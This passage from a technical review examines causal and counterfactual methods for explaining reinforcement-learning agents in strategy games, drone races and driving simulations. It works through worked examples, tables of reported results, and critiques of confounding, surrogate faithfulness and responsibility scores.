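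4. To answer "why this action?", the program follows the arrows from the variable that the action changes to the reward. It reports the beginning and the end of this chain and leaves out the middle.

The program answers "why not that action?" by comparing the two actions' chains and reporting the values that differ. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units, and has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. It builds a second depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The program constructs a counterfactual set of values, identical except that it has 3 depots. A template turns the contrast between 1 and 3 into the explanation that the agent prefers to build a depot to have more depots, because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

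The 3 in this example is what Madumal and colleagues call the optimal number of depots. Their formal definition instead simulates only the effects of the alternative action, and building barracks would have added barracks and left the number of depots at one. The answer therefore describes a state in which barracks would have been the better choice, and it suggests that the agent would have built barracks if it had had three depots. A researcher could check this by giving the agent that state and seeing what it builds, but the paper reports no such check.

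The purpose given for an action also comes from the graph, in which a person has drawn a path from every action to the reward. The program would therefore give the same purpose, destroying enemy units, for a pointless depot as for a vital one. The causal model doesn't include the agent's policy, so its equations describe how building a depot affects the game, not why the network chose to build it.

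Predicting the agent's next action therefore requires another rule. Each equation predicts the next value of its variable, and the program picks the equation whose prediction differs most from the actual value. It then guesses that equation's action, assuming that a good agent takes the action with the greatest effect. In StarCraft II, this guess was right 94.7 per cent of the time with linear equations, 91.8 per cent with decision trees and 91.4 per cent with small neural networks. In five simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, accuracy was between 56 and 86 per cent.

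Madumal and colleagues attribute the good result in StarCraft II to the game's clear causal structure. They don't compare it with always guessing the agent's most common action, so it is hard to tell how much the equations contribute. They also acknowledge that treating the relations among the nine variables as linear is a strong assumption. The agent played against a bot that comes with the game.

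The review *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) criticises the method for poor predictions and for needing a correct graph in advance. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the group that developed the method, adds a decision tree that represents the agent's policy. Saulières notes that the graph is still made by hand.

### Discovering the graph

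Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, let the data determine the arrows. They describe each step by named variables, such as the number of workers and the amount of money, and treat the action as one more variable. For every current variable *uᵢ* and every next-step variable *vⱼ*, the program applies this rule:

*uᵢ* → *vⱼ* if and only if *uᵢ* and *vⱼ* are dependent given all the other current variables.

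In other words, there is an arrow if *uᵢ* still helps to predict *vⱼ* when everything else about the current step is known.

The test must take the agent's action into account because the agent's habits create correlations. For example, if an agent usually builds barracks after the fifth minute, the game clock predicts the number of barracks without causing it. Once the action is accounted for, the clock adds no information about the number of barracks, and the false arrow between them disappears.

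The test also needs the agent's actions to vary. If the agent always built barracks at exactly the same times, its action would add no information beyond the time, and the true arrow from the action would disappear too. Yu and colleagues therefore added noise to a trained policy while recording 150,000 steps of a simulated moon lander.

They prove that the rule finds the right graph if the next-step variables are independent of each other given the current state and action, and if no two influences cancel out exactly and hide a real dependence. The proof also takes for granted that the recorded variables make up the whole state. Under these conditions, the rule finds the same arrows whatever policy the agent follows.

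An opponent can break these conditions. If a raid kills workers and destroys a depot in the same step, the two losses have a common cause outside the recorded variables, so they are not independent. The proof also requires the probabilities of the next state to stay fixed, but they change as the opponent learns. Yu and colleagues tested the method only on tasks without an opponent.

One of these tasks was Build-Marine, a StarCraft II exercise in which the agent has 15 minutes to train as many marines (soldiers) as possible. The discovered graph includes several rules that players know, such as that barracks require a depot and that marines come from barracks. It has no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the minerals that pay for everything. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent hadn't tried building more workers often enough to reveal the effect. A missing arrow can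 therefore result from how the agent plays rather than from how the game works.

To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps with the fitted model and the agent's policy, then follows the arrows to the reward. In one example, the agent increases its depots from 7 to 11. Its barracks then increase from 1 to 3 and later to 6, and six marines appear in the fourth step. The short explanation is that the agent builds depots because this leads to six marines.

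Yu and colleagues interpret the depots as allowing the agent to build barracks and making room for marines. But one depot is enough to allow barracks, and the agent already had seven. The chain shows how more depots could lead to more marines, but it doesn't show that there would have been fewer marines without the extra depots. This could be tested by replacing the action in the fitted model and simulating again. Yu and colleagues define such a comparison but don't give its result for this example.

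### Attention weights in the fitted model

The graph shows which variables matter for the next step but not how much they matter under a particular action. Yu and colleagues use attention weights for this. In the network that predicts *vⱼ*, each state variable has a learned key *kᵢ*, and the network computes the query *q* from the action alone. The weight of variable *i* is

*αᵢ* = exp(*kᵢ* · *q*) / (1 + Σ exp(*kₘ* · *q*)),

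where the sum runs over the state variables with arrows to *vⱼ*, and the 1 stands for the action's own contribution. Since the weights depend only on the action, "build barracks" gives money the same weight whether the agent is rich or poor. The program drops an arrow from the explanation of an action if its weight is below a chosen threshold.

The attention weights belong to the model that predicts the game. The agent's policy is a separate network that may not use attention at all, so the weights don't show what the agent attends to. A large weight on money means that money helps to predict the number of barracks after the agent decides to build some, but the agent may not have considered its money before deciding.

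Even as a claim about the game, this interpretation of the weights needs support. The network's design provides some support because it encodes each variable separately, so a weight on money does refer to money. However, a variable with a small weight can contribute more than one with a large weight, as with the quiet attacker in the earlier example.

A test in an artificial environment, where the true dependencies were known, provides further support. Yu and colleagues gave the environment four actions and five state variables, two of which rise together without influencing each other. They then measured how accurately three methods recovered the dependencies under each action.

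| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Discovered graph with attention weights | 99.3% |
| Separate statistical tests for each action | 97.0% |
| Attention weights without a discovered graph | 90.0% |

In Build-Marine, the model fitted without the discovered graph gave game time a weight of about 0.78 in predicting the number of supply depots when the agent built them. The resulting explanation was that there were four depots because the game time was 140. Time predicts the number of depots well because the agent builds more as the game goes on, but it doesn't cause them to be built.

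The justification for the causal reading therefore comes mostly from the statistical tests, which remove arrows that would be included based on attention alone. The test with the known answer also checks only whether a dependency is present, so it doesn't justify reading a weight of 0.6 as twice the influence of a weight of 0.3.

Yu and colleagues also train policies on games that the causal model simulates, and argue that this makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. This is somewhat persuasive for explaining how training produced a habit. For example, an agent trained in a simulation where workers bring in no money has little reason to build them. But the trained policy is still a separate network, and the causal model's arrows don't show how that network turns observations into actions.

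### Unit counts and regression trees

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, argue that arrows tied to single actions don't suit strategy games, because many units act at the same time. They use MicroRTS, a small strategy game played on a 16 × 16 board. Bases produce workers, and barracks produce light, heavy and ranged fighting units. Experts chose the variables, which are the numbers of each kind of unit and building on each side.

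1. The program replays games of the trained agent and records the counts whenever they change.
2. For each ordered pair of variables, it fits a model that predicts the change in one count from the other count and all the remaining variables. The model adds up the predictions of many small regression trees, each of which sorts the cases by a few yes-or-no questions.
3. It compares the predictions for two values of the supposed cause, the average and one standard deviation above it, while the other variables stay the same. The difference is the estimated effect.
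4. It keeps the arrow if the central 95 per cent of the estimates lies entirely above or entirely below zero.

Fitting produces a global graph for all the games and local graphs that give the strength of each arrow in a particular position. In one local graph, the blue agent's barracks increase its ranged units, which reduce the red opponent's heavy units. Zhang and colleagues describe this chain as a promising strategy, and in the following steps a new ranged unit killed a heavy one. They also simulated producing a blue heavy unit, as another arrow suggested, and it too killed a red heavy unit. Both outcomes are consistent with the arrows, but a single kill doesn't show how many heavy units red would have had without the new unit.

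These arrows reflect both the rules of the game and the choices of both players. Blue barracks lead to blue ranged units because barracks can produce them and this agent chooses to build them. The arrow from blue ranged units to red heavy units also depends on how the opponent replaces its losses. The opponent was always the same bot, the winner of a 2020 MicroRTS competition, so the same agent might yield a different graph against another opponent.

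Some arrows also depend on the 95 per cent threshold. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 90 to 95 per cent, one global graph lost five arrows, including those from the blue base to blue workers and from red barracks to red heavy units. Both influences are built into the game's rules, so a missing arrow is weak evidence that there is no influence. At 99 per cent, the graph also lost the two arrows between blue heavy and blue ranged units. In an earlier example, they had interpreted such a pair as a trade-off in what the agent produces.

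To test the graphs, Zhang and colleagues recorded 200 games or trials of a trained agent in each of four environments. They then predicted the agent's action mainly from the variables with arrows pointing to that action. The table compares the accuracy of these predictions with that of simpler models. It also compares the time needed to build the graph with the time taken by FCI, the faster of two established algorithms based on independence tests.

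| Environment | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | Time, FCI | Time, CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

CausalXRL beats the decision tree by 5.7 points in MicroRTS-Lite, 3.6 in LunarLander and 1.9 in PongDuel, but the decision tree is better in CartPole. These results only partly support Zhang and colleagues' report of larger gains in more complex environments, because the gain is smaller in PongDuel than in the simpler LunarLander.

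The gains may also have little to do with causality. A sum of many trees usually predicts better than a single tree, whichever graph is used, so the fairest comparison would be with the same kind of regression without a graph. The test also left out every position for which the graph had no arrow leading to the action, and the predictions used some variables that the graph doesn't count as causes.

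The speed advantage is clearer. With 14 variables, the program fits one model for each of 182 ordered pairs, while independence testing may require checking many combinations of variables for each pair. But a fast method can still find the wrong arrows, and unlike Yu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues don't compare their graphs with a known answer.

### When the opponent is the missing confounder

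All three methods can give wrong effects if a confounder is missing from the recorded variables. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that none is missing, which they call conditional ignorability, and justify this by saying that they include all relevant state variables. This is doubtful for a list of unit counts, which leaves out the units' positions and the opponent's plans.

The causal models control for one confounder, elapsed time, because many counts grow together as a game goes on. But elapsed time doesn't account for differences in how opponents play from the start.

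An invented example shows how much damage this can do. In the table, an agent plays 100 games against opponents that rush, meaning that they attack early with a small army, and 100 against opponents that build up their economy first. The agent recognises the style and builds early barracks in 80 of the games against rushers, but in only 20 of the others.

| Opponent | With barracks | Without barracks | Effect of barracks |
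|---|---|---|---|
| Rushes | 32 wins in 80 games (40%) | 6 wins in 20 games (30%) | +10 points |
| Builds up | 18 wins in 20 games (90%) | 64 wins in 80 games (80%) | +10 points |
| All games | 50 wins in 100 games (50%) | 70 wins in 100 games (70%) | −20 points |

Barracks help by 10 points against either kind of opponent, but in the pooled games they seem to hurt by 20 because the agent builds them mostly against rushers, who are hard to beat with or without barracks. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

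The pooled rate weights the opponents by how often the agent built barracks against them, whereas an intervention would leave the mix of opponents unchanged:

*P*(win | barracks) = 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%

*P*(win | do(barracks)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%

The same calculation without barracks gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%, so the effect is +10 points.

A causal model that leaves out the opponent's style would therefore give the arrow from barracks to winning the wrong sign. The 95 per cent rule would still keep the arrow, because the 95 per cent range for the pooled difference in these 200 games is about −33 to −7 points, which excludes zero. More games would only narrow the range around the wrong value.

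If the recordings include the opponent's style, the model can adjust for it. Adjusting for counts of enemy units may work almost as well when the counts reveal a rush in time. Games with hidden information are harder because the recordings may omit something that one player knew. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Human-Guided Human-Machine Interaction with Private Information* (2022) treats a player's private information in a two-player game as a hidden confounder. It estimates the effects with an instrumental variable, which influences the action and so helps separate the action's effect from that of the hidden information.

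Hidden influences also cause this damage in practice. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents on recordings of 12 Atari games with part of the picture missing. In Pong, the player who made the recordings had watched the score and the opponent's paddle, but the learning agent could see neither. Agents trained with a method that allows for hidden influences outperformed ordinary agents in all 12 games. The study aimed to improve play rather than explain it, and the opponents followed fixed programs.

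With trained agents, unlike human players, a researcher can record the probability with which the agent chose each action. These probabilities can correct the pooled figures even if nobody recorded the opponent's style. Each game is weighted by one divided by the probability of the action the agent took. A win with barracks against a rusher counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and one against the other kind of opponent counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The wins with barracks then add up to 32 × 1.25 + 18 × 5 = 130 out of 200, or 65 per cent. For games without barracks the weights are swapped, and the wins add up to 6 × 5 + 64 × 1.25 = 110 out of 200, or 55 per cent. Both percentages match the true effects of intervening.

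This correction works because information about the opponent could affect the agent's choice only through those probabilities. It fails for an agent that always takes the same action in a given situation, since the recordings then contain no other action to compare. It also can't be used for a variable such as the number of red heavy units, which results from many decisions on both sides. None of the three methods uses the agent's own probabilities.

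A more direct solution is to make part of the action random. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) adds a small random shift to each action before the environment carries it out, so that *Aₜ* becomes *Aₜ* + *δAₜ*. Nothing about the opponent can influence the shift, so any systematic relation between the shifts and the total reward is causal. The method then looks for the summary of the shifts that best explains differences in reward. Shifts suit numerical actions, such as the thrust of a drone. For a choice such as whether to build barracks, a researcher could occasionally choose at random, or restore a saved game and try both options.

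### Accurate predictions with the wrong arrows

Madumal et al. and Zhang et al. both use the accuracy of predicted actions as evidence that their models are faithful. But a variable can predict an action without influencing it. Suppose that, in the barracks example, every rusher kills one of the agent's workers early and no other opponent does. One model has an arrow to the decision to build barracks from the enemy's rush, and another has an arrow to it from the lost worker. Both predict barracks against rushers and no barracks otherwise, so both are right in 80 per cent of games.

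No amount of such recordings can distinguish the two models, because the rush and the lost worker always occur together. Their predictions differ for a rush that the worker survives, when the second model predicts that the agent would be much less likely to build barracks. To test this, somebody would have to create that situation and observe whether the agent builds them.

The wrong arrow can even predict better than the right one. In the pooled games, predicting a win whenever the agent has no barracks, and a loss otherwise, is right in 120 of 200 games. The opposite rule, which reflects the fact that barracks help, is right in only 80.

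Low accuracy doesn't prove that the arrows are wrong either, because the agent may be choosing at random. At the equilibrium of the two-gate game, even a perfect model of the attacker can predict its gate correctly at most two-thirds of the time. Comparing predicted probabilities with the policy's actual probabilities would avoid this problem, but it still wouldn't show which variables the policy uses.

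### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simpler model that a researcher fits to an agent's behaviour and studies in place of the agent. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as surrogates, intended to match the policy's behaviour in the recorded games and not its internal reasoning. This limitation is unavoidable because the program that fits the graph has no access to the inside of the network. Two networks that work differently but make the same decisions in the recorded games will get the same surrogate.

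The Pong agent with the kill shot, for example, may have performed a memorised sequence of moves without following the ball. Another agent might follow the ball and make the same moves against the same predictable opponent. A surrogate fitted to recordings of either agent could include an arrow from the ball to the paddle, but the arrow would be correct only for the agent that follows the ball.

A stricter way to test a surrogate is to use it to play the game. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, did this for a team of four StarCraft II tanks that had learned to fight a group of enemies. Their program compressed 1,000 recorded games into a short script of the moves that at least two of the tanks share in each time interval. In the script, the tanks first back away and spread out, then advance and fire at one enemy after another. Tanks that followed the script won 93.2 per cent of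 their games, compared with 93.7 per cent for the trained policy.

Wai and colleagues also changed parts of the script. Without the moves that spread the tanks out, the script won only 19.8 per cent of games. This is an intervention, so it is good evidence that spreading out helps this script win. Wai and colleagues conclude from the similar win rates of the full script and the policy that the script faithfully represents the coordination the policy learned.

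That conclusion is fair about the sequence of moves, but not about how the policy chooses them. The script depends only on the time, whereas the policy receives new observations at every step. They can win equally often because the scenario varies little from game to game. The difference would soon matter against an opponent that learns, which could prepare for every move in the script.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, avoid the problem of missing confounders by building a model in which every influence on the action passes through named concepts. They keep a trained policy fixed and add a final stage that translates the policy's last internal layer into these concepts and computes the action from them alone. For a simulated aircraft that follows another, the concepts include "climb" and "lead pursuit".

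Rountree and colleagues point out that the effects they measure are those of the new stage. If that stage controls the aircraft, the explanation concerns the system that makes the decisions. If the original policy stays in control, the new stage is another surrogate, and the original policy's final layer may compute the same turn differently.

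## Replaying a game with one decision changed

A causal model fitted to recordings describes what usually follows from an action. Researchers who have the game itself can test whether a particular decision lost a particular game by restoring a saved position, changing that decision and playing on. Every method of this kind has to assume something about how the other players behave after the change, and the result can depend heavily on that assumption.

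### What the opponent does in the changed game

In one round of the two-gate game, the attacker goes left, the guard goes right, and the attacker scores 2. The table shows what the attacker would have scored if the guard had gone left instead, under three assumptions about the attacker's move.

| Attacker's move in the changed round | Attacker's score | Cost of the guard's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
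| It keeps its move, left | 0 | 2 |
| It draws again from its equilibrium strategy | 2/3 on average | 4/3 |
| It makes its best response, right | 1 | 1 |

Changing the guard's choice while keeping the attacker's move the same shows how the guard's choice affected this round. Both players choose at the same time, so the attacker could not have reacted to a different choice. This is the counterfactual in the strict sense, because the random number used to pick the attacker's move stays the same.

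Letting the attacker draw again gives a figure that is easy to misread, because it compares one actual score with an average. If the guard goes right and the attacker draws again, the attacker also scores 2/3 on average, since it goes left one time in three and then scores 2. Averaged over equilibrium play, the guard's choice makes no difference, and the 4/3 is due to bad luck. Letting the opponent draw again for the original decision too, and comparing the two averages, avoids this misreading.

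To judge a habit, it is useful to assume that the opponent plays a best response to it. An attacker that knew the guard's habit would score 1 point per round if the guard always went left and 2 if it always went right, so always going right is worse for the guard by 1 point per round.

In longer games, the opponent sees the changed decision and can react to it, so replaying its recorded moves soon stops making sense. If the racing drone flew straight instead of swinging wide at the gate, a pursuer repeating its recorded commands would be responding to a manoeuvre that never happened. In chess, the recorded reply might be illegal. Researchers therefore usually keep the opponent's policy the same and let the opponent respond to what it now observes.

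Replaying a game with one decision changed measures how much that decision mattered against that particular opponent. An opponent trained after the change might learn a better response. An alternative move may also look very strong only because it leads to positions that the opponent never encountered in training.

### Randomising actions to find what mattered

A long game contains thousands of decisions, so replaying each one with every alternative would take too long. Some methods look for the decisions that mattered by replacing actions with random ones. If the result hardly changes, the original action can't have mattered much. StateMask, a method from 2023, uses this idea to find the moments in a game that were critical to the final reward.

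In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues apply the idea to the members of a team. Their method, EMAI, needs only each agent's observations and actions.

1. The trained team plays 500 games, which gives its average reward *J*(*π*).
2. Each agent gets a masking agent, a second policy that decides at every step whether the first one acts normally or at random.
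3. Training adjusts the masking agents to keep |*J*(*π*) − *J*(masked)| small, where *J*(masked) is the average reward with the random actions. It also gives them a bonus for every action they randomise.
4. If the masking agents are unlikely to randomise an agent's action at some step, that agent counts as important at that step.

The masking agents learn together, so they can account for actions that matter only in combination or only later. For example, if two defenders cover the same path and either could hold it alone, randomising one does no harm, but randomising both does. The masking agents can learn to randomise only one.

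To test the ranking, Chen and colleagues randomised the top-ranked agent's action at every step and measured the change in reward. They divided this by the change from doing the same to a randomly chosen agent, so a value of 1 means the ranking is no better than chance. The table shows the results for the five tasks with an opposing team.

| Task | StateMask | Value function | Gradients | EMAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
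| StarCraft II, mixed army | 2.45 | 2.87 | 2.66 | 4.34 |
| StarCraft II, 27 marines against 30 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.60 |
| StarCraft II, 8 marines | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.24 | 1.86 |
| Football, counter-attack | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| Football, three against one | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.22 |

EMAI did best in every task, but in football its top-ranked player mattered only 22 to 34 per cent more than one picked at random. The comparison also favours EMAI, because the test randomises actions and measures reward, which is nearly what EMAI trains on. StateMask compares moments rather than agents, so Chen and colleagues had to adapt it by treating each agent's teammates as part of the environment.

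Another experiment depends less on the training. Chen and colleagues collected the actions that important agents had taken in high-scoring games. In new games, they looked for a similar earlier situation and made the top-ranked agent repeat the action taken then. In the counter-attack task, this raised the reward by 1.44 with EMAI's ranking and by at most 0.07 with the other rankings. In the three-against-one task, the gain was only 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

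Some of the rankings also reveal tactics that are easy to miss. In the game of 27 marines against 30, EMAI picked out the marines on the flanks, which were spreading out to half surround the larger army while others did most of the visible fighting. In football, it picked the player with the ball, then the one running to receive it, and finally the scorer, all of whom a viewer could have guessed.

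The opponents in all five tasks were the games' built-in teams, which don't learn. This matters especially for mixed strategies. In the two-gate game, the attacker's exact probabilities matter only against an opponent that can adapt to them. Against the equilibrium guard, the attacker scores 2/3 on average at either gate, so replacing its choice with a coin toss doesn't change its average score, and a masking agent would learn that the choice is unimportant. But a guard that learned about the coin toss would always go left and hold the attacker to an average of 1/2.

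A random action is also a poor substitute for a sensible alternative. A racing drone would probably crash if it chose its thrust at random while passing through a gate, so the moment would count as critical even if every competent pilot would have flown the same line. Randomising finds the moments when a mistake would do serious harm, but the agent didn't always have more than one sensible option at those moments. Because EMAI uses the size of the change in reward, an agent that plays badly can also count as important, since the team would do better if that agent acted at random.

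### Simulating what other drivers might have done

Random actions can show when an agent mattered, but not what it was responding to. To find that out, one can change what the other agents do and see whether the agent still takes the same action. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues do this for a simulated self-driving car in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024). Their method, CEMA, follows a psychological theory that people choose causes by imagining worlds similar to the real one and picking the factors that most often occur together with the event across those worlds.

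In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, and the car changes lanes. When a passenger asks why, CEMA goes through four steps.

1. It returns the simulation to a point before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 worlds from there. In each one, it draws a destination and a path for every other vehicle from a prediction of what that vehicle might do.
3. It records whether the car changes lanes in each world, how the other vehicles move, and parts of the car's reward such as travel time and collisions.
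4. It compares the average rewards in worlds with and without the lane change to find out what the change was for. To find out what brought it about, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from yes-or-no features of the other vehicles, such as "slows down", and ranks the features by their weights.

The resulting explanation was that the lane change shortened the journey, because the other vehicle was slower and about to turn right. In all four scenarios, the causes CEMA selected agreed with explanations the driving system's developers had written earlier. When Gyevnar and colleagues increased the traffic to 20 vehicles, giving 180 features, CEMA still found the main causes.

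CEMA's comparison of rewards can mislead because the car chooses whether to change lanes. In a randomised trial, to which Gyevnar and colleagues liken the comparison, chance decides who gets the treatment. Suppose the vehicle ahead slows down in half of the worlds, and the car changes lanes only in those. The journey then takes 30 seconds instead of the 35 it would have taken behind that vehicle. In the other worlds, the car stays in its lane and takes 29 seconds. Changing lanes would appear to add a second, although it saves five. CEMA reduces this risk by returning only to the moment just before the action when it compares rewards, so the car has had little time to detect how the worlds differ. Forcing the car to change lanes in every world, and then forcing it to stay, would remove the risk.

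The regression can also treat an effect of the lane change as a cause. One feature is whether another vehicle is slower than the car, measured during and after the lane change. Once the car has a free lane, it can speed up, which makes the other vehicle slower by comparison, so part of that feature's weight may come from the lane change itself. The feature "slows down" doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the other vehicle.

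In a survey of 200 people, CEMA's explanations got ratings at least as high as the best ones written by other participants. These ratings are evidence that the explanations are plausible. The better evidence that they are faithful is that CEMA identifies causes by running the car's actual planner in changed situations.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA only on driving, which isn't a zero-sum game. Other drivers have their own destinations and gain nothing by misleading the car. In a two-sided contest, the opponent's goal is usually obvious, so CEMA would have to vary the opponent's plan rather than its goal. A copy of the opponent's trained policy could supply plausible plans, though the explanations would then hold only for that opponent.

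### A language model that questions the simulator

CEMA samples its worlds at random and uses regression to find the causes. AXIS, the system presented in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a language model to choose the experiments. The model receives a description of the scene, the passenger's question and four commands: add a vehicle, remove one, change how one behaves from a given time onward, or look up what one was doing. After each simulation, it writes a provisional explanation and picks the next command. It writes a final answer when it has enough information or after ten rounds. On average, the models stopped after about five rounds.

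For the lane change, when one model made the car stay in its lane, the car had to slow down sharply. When the model instead kept the other vehicle from merging, the car carried on without changing lanes. Together, these interventions support the explanation that the car moved to avoid the merging vehicle. Another model, working without the simulator, wrote that the merging vehicle had moved ahead and created space, which is the opposite of what happened.

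Gyevnár and colleagues tested explanations from five language models on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's, and used the explanations to predict the car's goal and next action. The table compares each model's results with and without AXIS.

| Language model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
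|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, but the reported gains are probably overestimates. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the round whose explanation had the best combined score for correctness and preference, and the same judge gave both scores. Picking the best of several attempts raises the average even if the attempts differ only by chance. Each average also has an uncertainty of about 0.3, which is larger than some of the gains.

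The predictions are a more useful test because they measure whether an explanation is accurate about the car's behaviour. Four models improved on predictions of the goal, but three got worse on predictions of the next action, and two of those three ended up below the 53 per cent that the judge achieved with no explanation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models' longer explanations included more causes and confused the judge. They recommend a study with human participants, which could check this.

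The language models also handled irrational behaviour and hidden vehicles poorly. In two scenarios another driver behaved irrationally, but the models mostly ignored it and never tested the effect of making a vehicle behave that way. In three others, a building or other obstacle hid a vehicle. The models had been told that vehicles could be hidden, yet they either missed the hidden vehicle's influence or treated every other vehicle as hidden. In a contest, feints and ambushes depend on misleading behaviour and hidden units, so a model that assumes sensible behaviour might never run the experiment that would reveal them.

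Even so, a language model could use such commands to replay the FortAttack decoy without the charge. The simulation's result would be good evidence whatever the language model had predicted, and anyone could repeat the experiment.

### Dividing an outcome among agents

When several agents produce a result together, replacing one at a time can give misleading answers. Of two defenders who could each have held a path alone, for example, neither seems to have contributed anything. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by considering every group of agents. It imagines the agents joining one after another and averages what each adds over all possible orders. For two agents, where *v* is the result that a group achieves, agent 1's share is

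*φ₁* = ½ [*v*(1) − *v*(nobody)] + ½ [*v*(1 and 2) − *v*(2)].

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses it to divide responsibility for a crash. Two vehicles approach a snowy junction and collide because neither brakes. If they had braked, vehicle 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and vehicle 2 with probability 0.6. The value of a group is the probability of a crash when its members don't brake and all other vehicles do.

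| Vehicles that don't brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only vehicle 1 | 0.6 |
| Only vehicle 2 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

Vehicle 1's share is ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and vehicle 2's is ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. Vehicle 1 bears more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work, so it could have done more to prevent the crash. The shares add up to 0.88 instead of 1 because the probability of a crash would have been 0.12 even if both had braked. If both had braked and crashed anyway, each would get a share of 0.

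This calculation also depends on what the agents outside the group do, and Mu and Najib assume that they do whatever makes the outcome least likely. That suits a crash, which nobody wants, but not a contest. In the two-gate round where the attacker scored 2, the outcome to divide could be the attacker's score. If only the attacker keeps its move, the guard blocks it and the score is 0. If only the guard keeps its move, the attacker has to minimise its own score, so it walks into the guard and gets 0. Each player therefore receives a share of 1. The guard's share makes sense, since going right let the attacker through, but the attacker gets its share only because of the assumption that it might have lost on purpose.

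Mu and Najib mention that one could instead assume that the other agents maximise a desirable outcome, but in a zero-sum game an outcome that is desirable for one side is undesirable for the other. It would be better to treat the opposing side as part of the environment and divide the result only among teammates. The researcher would still have to choose whether the opponents keep their policy or adapt to each group of teammates.

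Shapley values show how much each agent contributed, but not how. Triantafyllou and colleagues' agent-specific effects measure how much of an action's effect passes through the reactions of other agents. Suppose the leader in a drone race ends up 5 metres ahead of its pursuer if it swings wide and 2 metres ahead if it flies straight. The total effect of swinging wide is then 3 metres. To find the part that passes through the pursuer, a researcher makes the leader fly straight but has the pursuer act exactly as it would have if the leader had swung wide. If the lead is now 6 metres, the pursuer's reaction adds 4 metres to the lead, and the leader's longer path reduces it by 1 metre.

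This distinction is especially useful for feints. A feint that the opponent ignores achieves nothing, so almost all of its effect comes through the opponent's reaction. For the FortAttack decoy, an experimenter could keep the charging attacker in place but make the guards act as they did during the charge. If the quiet attacker still got through, the guards' reaction, rather than any other effect of the charge, would explain its success. Such a game could never arise in ordinary play, so the experimenter must control every agent's actions.

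### A score for emergence

Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, a preprint, tries to measure emergence with similar replays. The method replaces some agents with ones that act at random and estimates how the result changes. It then calculates a synergy index,

*SI* = (*Y*(all) − Σ *Y*(*i* alone)) / max(*Y*(all), Σ *Y*(*i* alone)),

where *Y*(all) is the result with every agent active, *Y*(*i* alone) is the result when only agent *i* is active and the others act at random, and the sums run over all agents. A positive index is supposed to mean that the group achieves more than the sum of its members.

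For pairs of agents, Weinberg also defines a synergy score. With only two agents, it is

*σ* = *Y*(both) − *Y*(neither) − *φ₁* − *φ₂*,

where *φ₁* and *φ₂* are the losses from replacing agent 1 or agent 2 alone. Positive scores are supposed to mean cooperation and negative ones interference.

Three invented games show whether these numbers measure what they should. A standard comparison is the interaction, *Y*(both) − *Y*(1 alone) − *Y*(2 alone) + *Y*(neither), which is 0 when each agent adds the same amount to *Y* whether or not the other is active.

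| Game | Neither | 1 alone | 2 alone | Both | Interaction | *SI* | *σ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent adds 5 points to 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Success needs both agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Either agent is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |

In the game where each agent adds 5 points, the agents don't affect each other's contribution, yet the synergy index is negative because it counts the starting 10 points once for the group and twice for the separate agents. The index therefore depends on where the scale of points starts. The pairwise score *σ* is worse because its sign is reversed, and a little algebra shows that it always equals minus the interaction. It indicates interference when success needs both agents and cooperation when one of them is superfluous.

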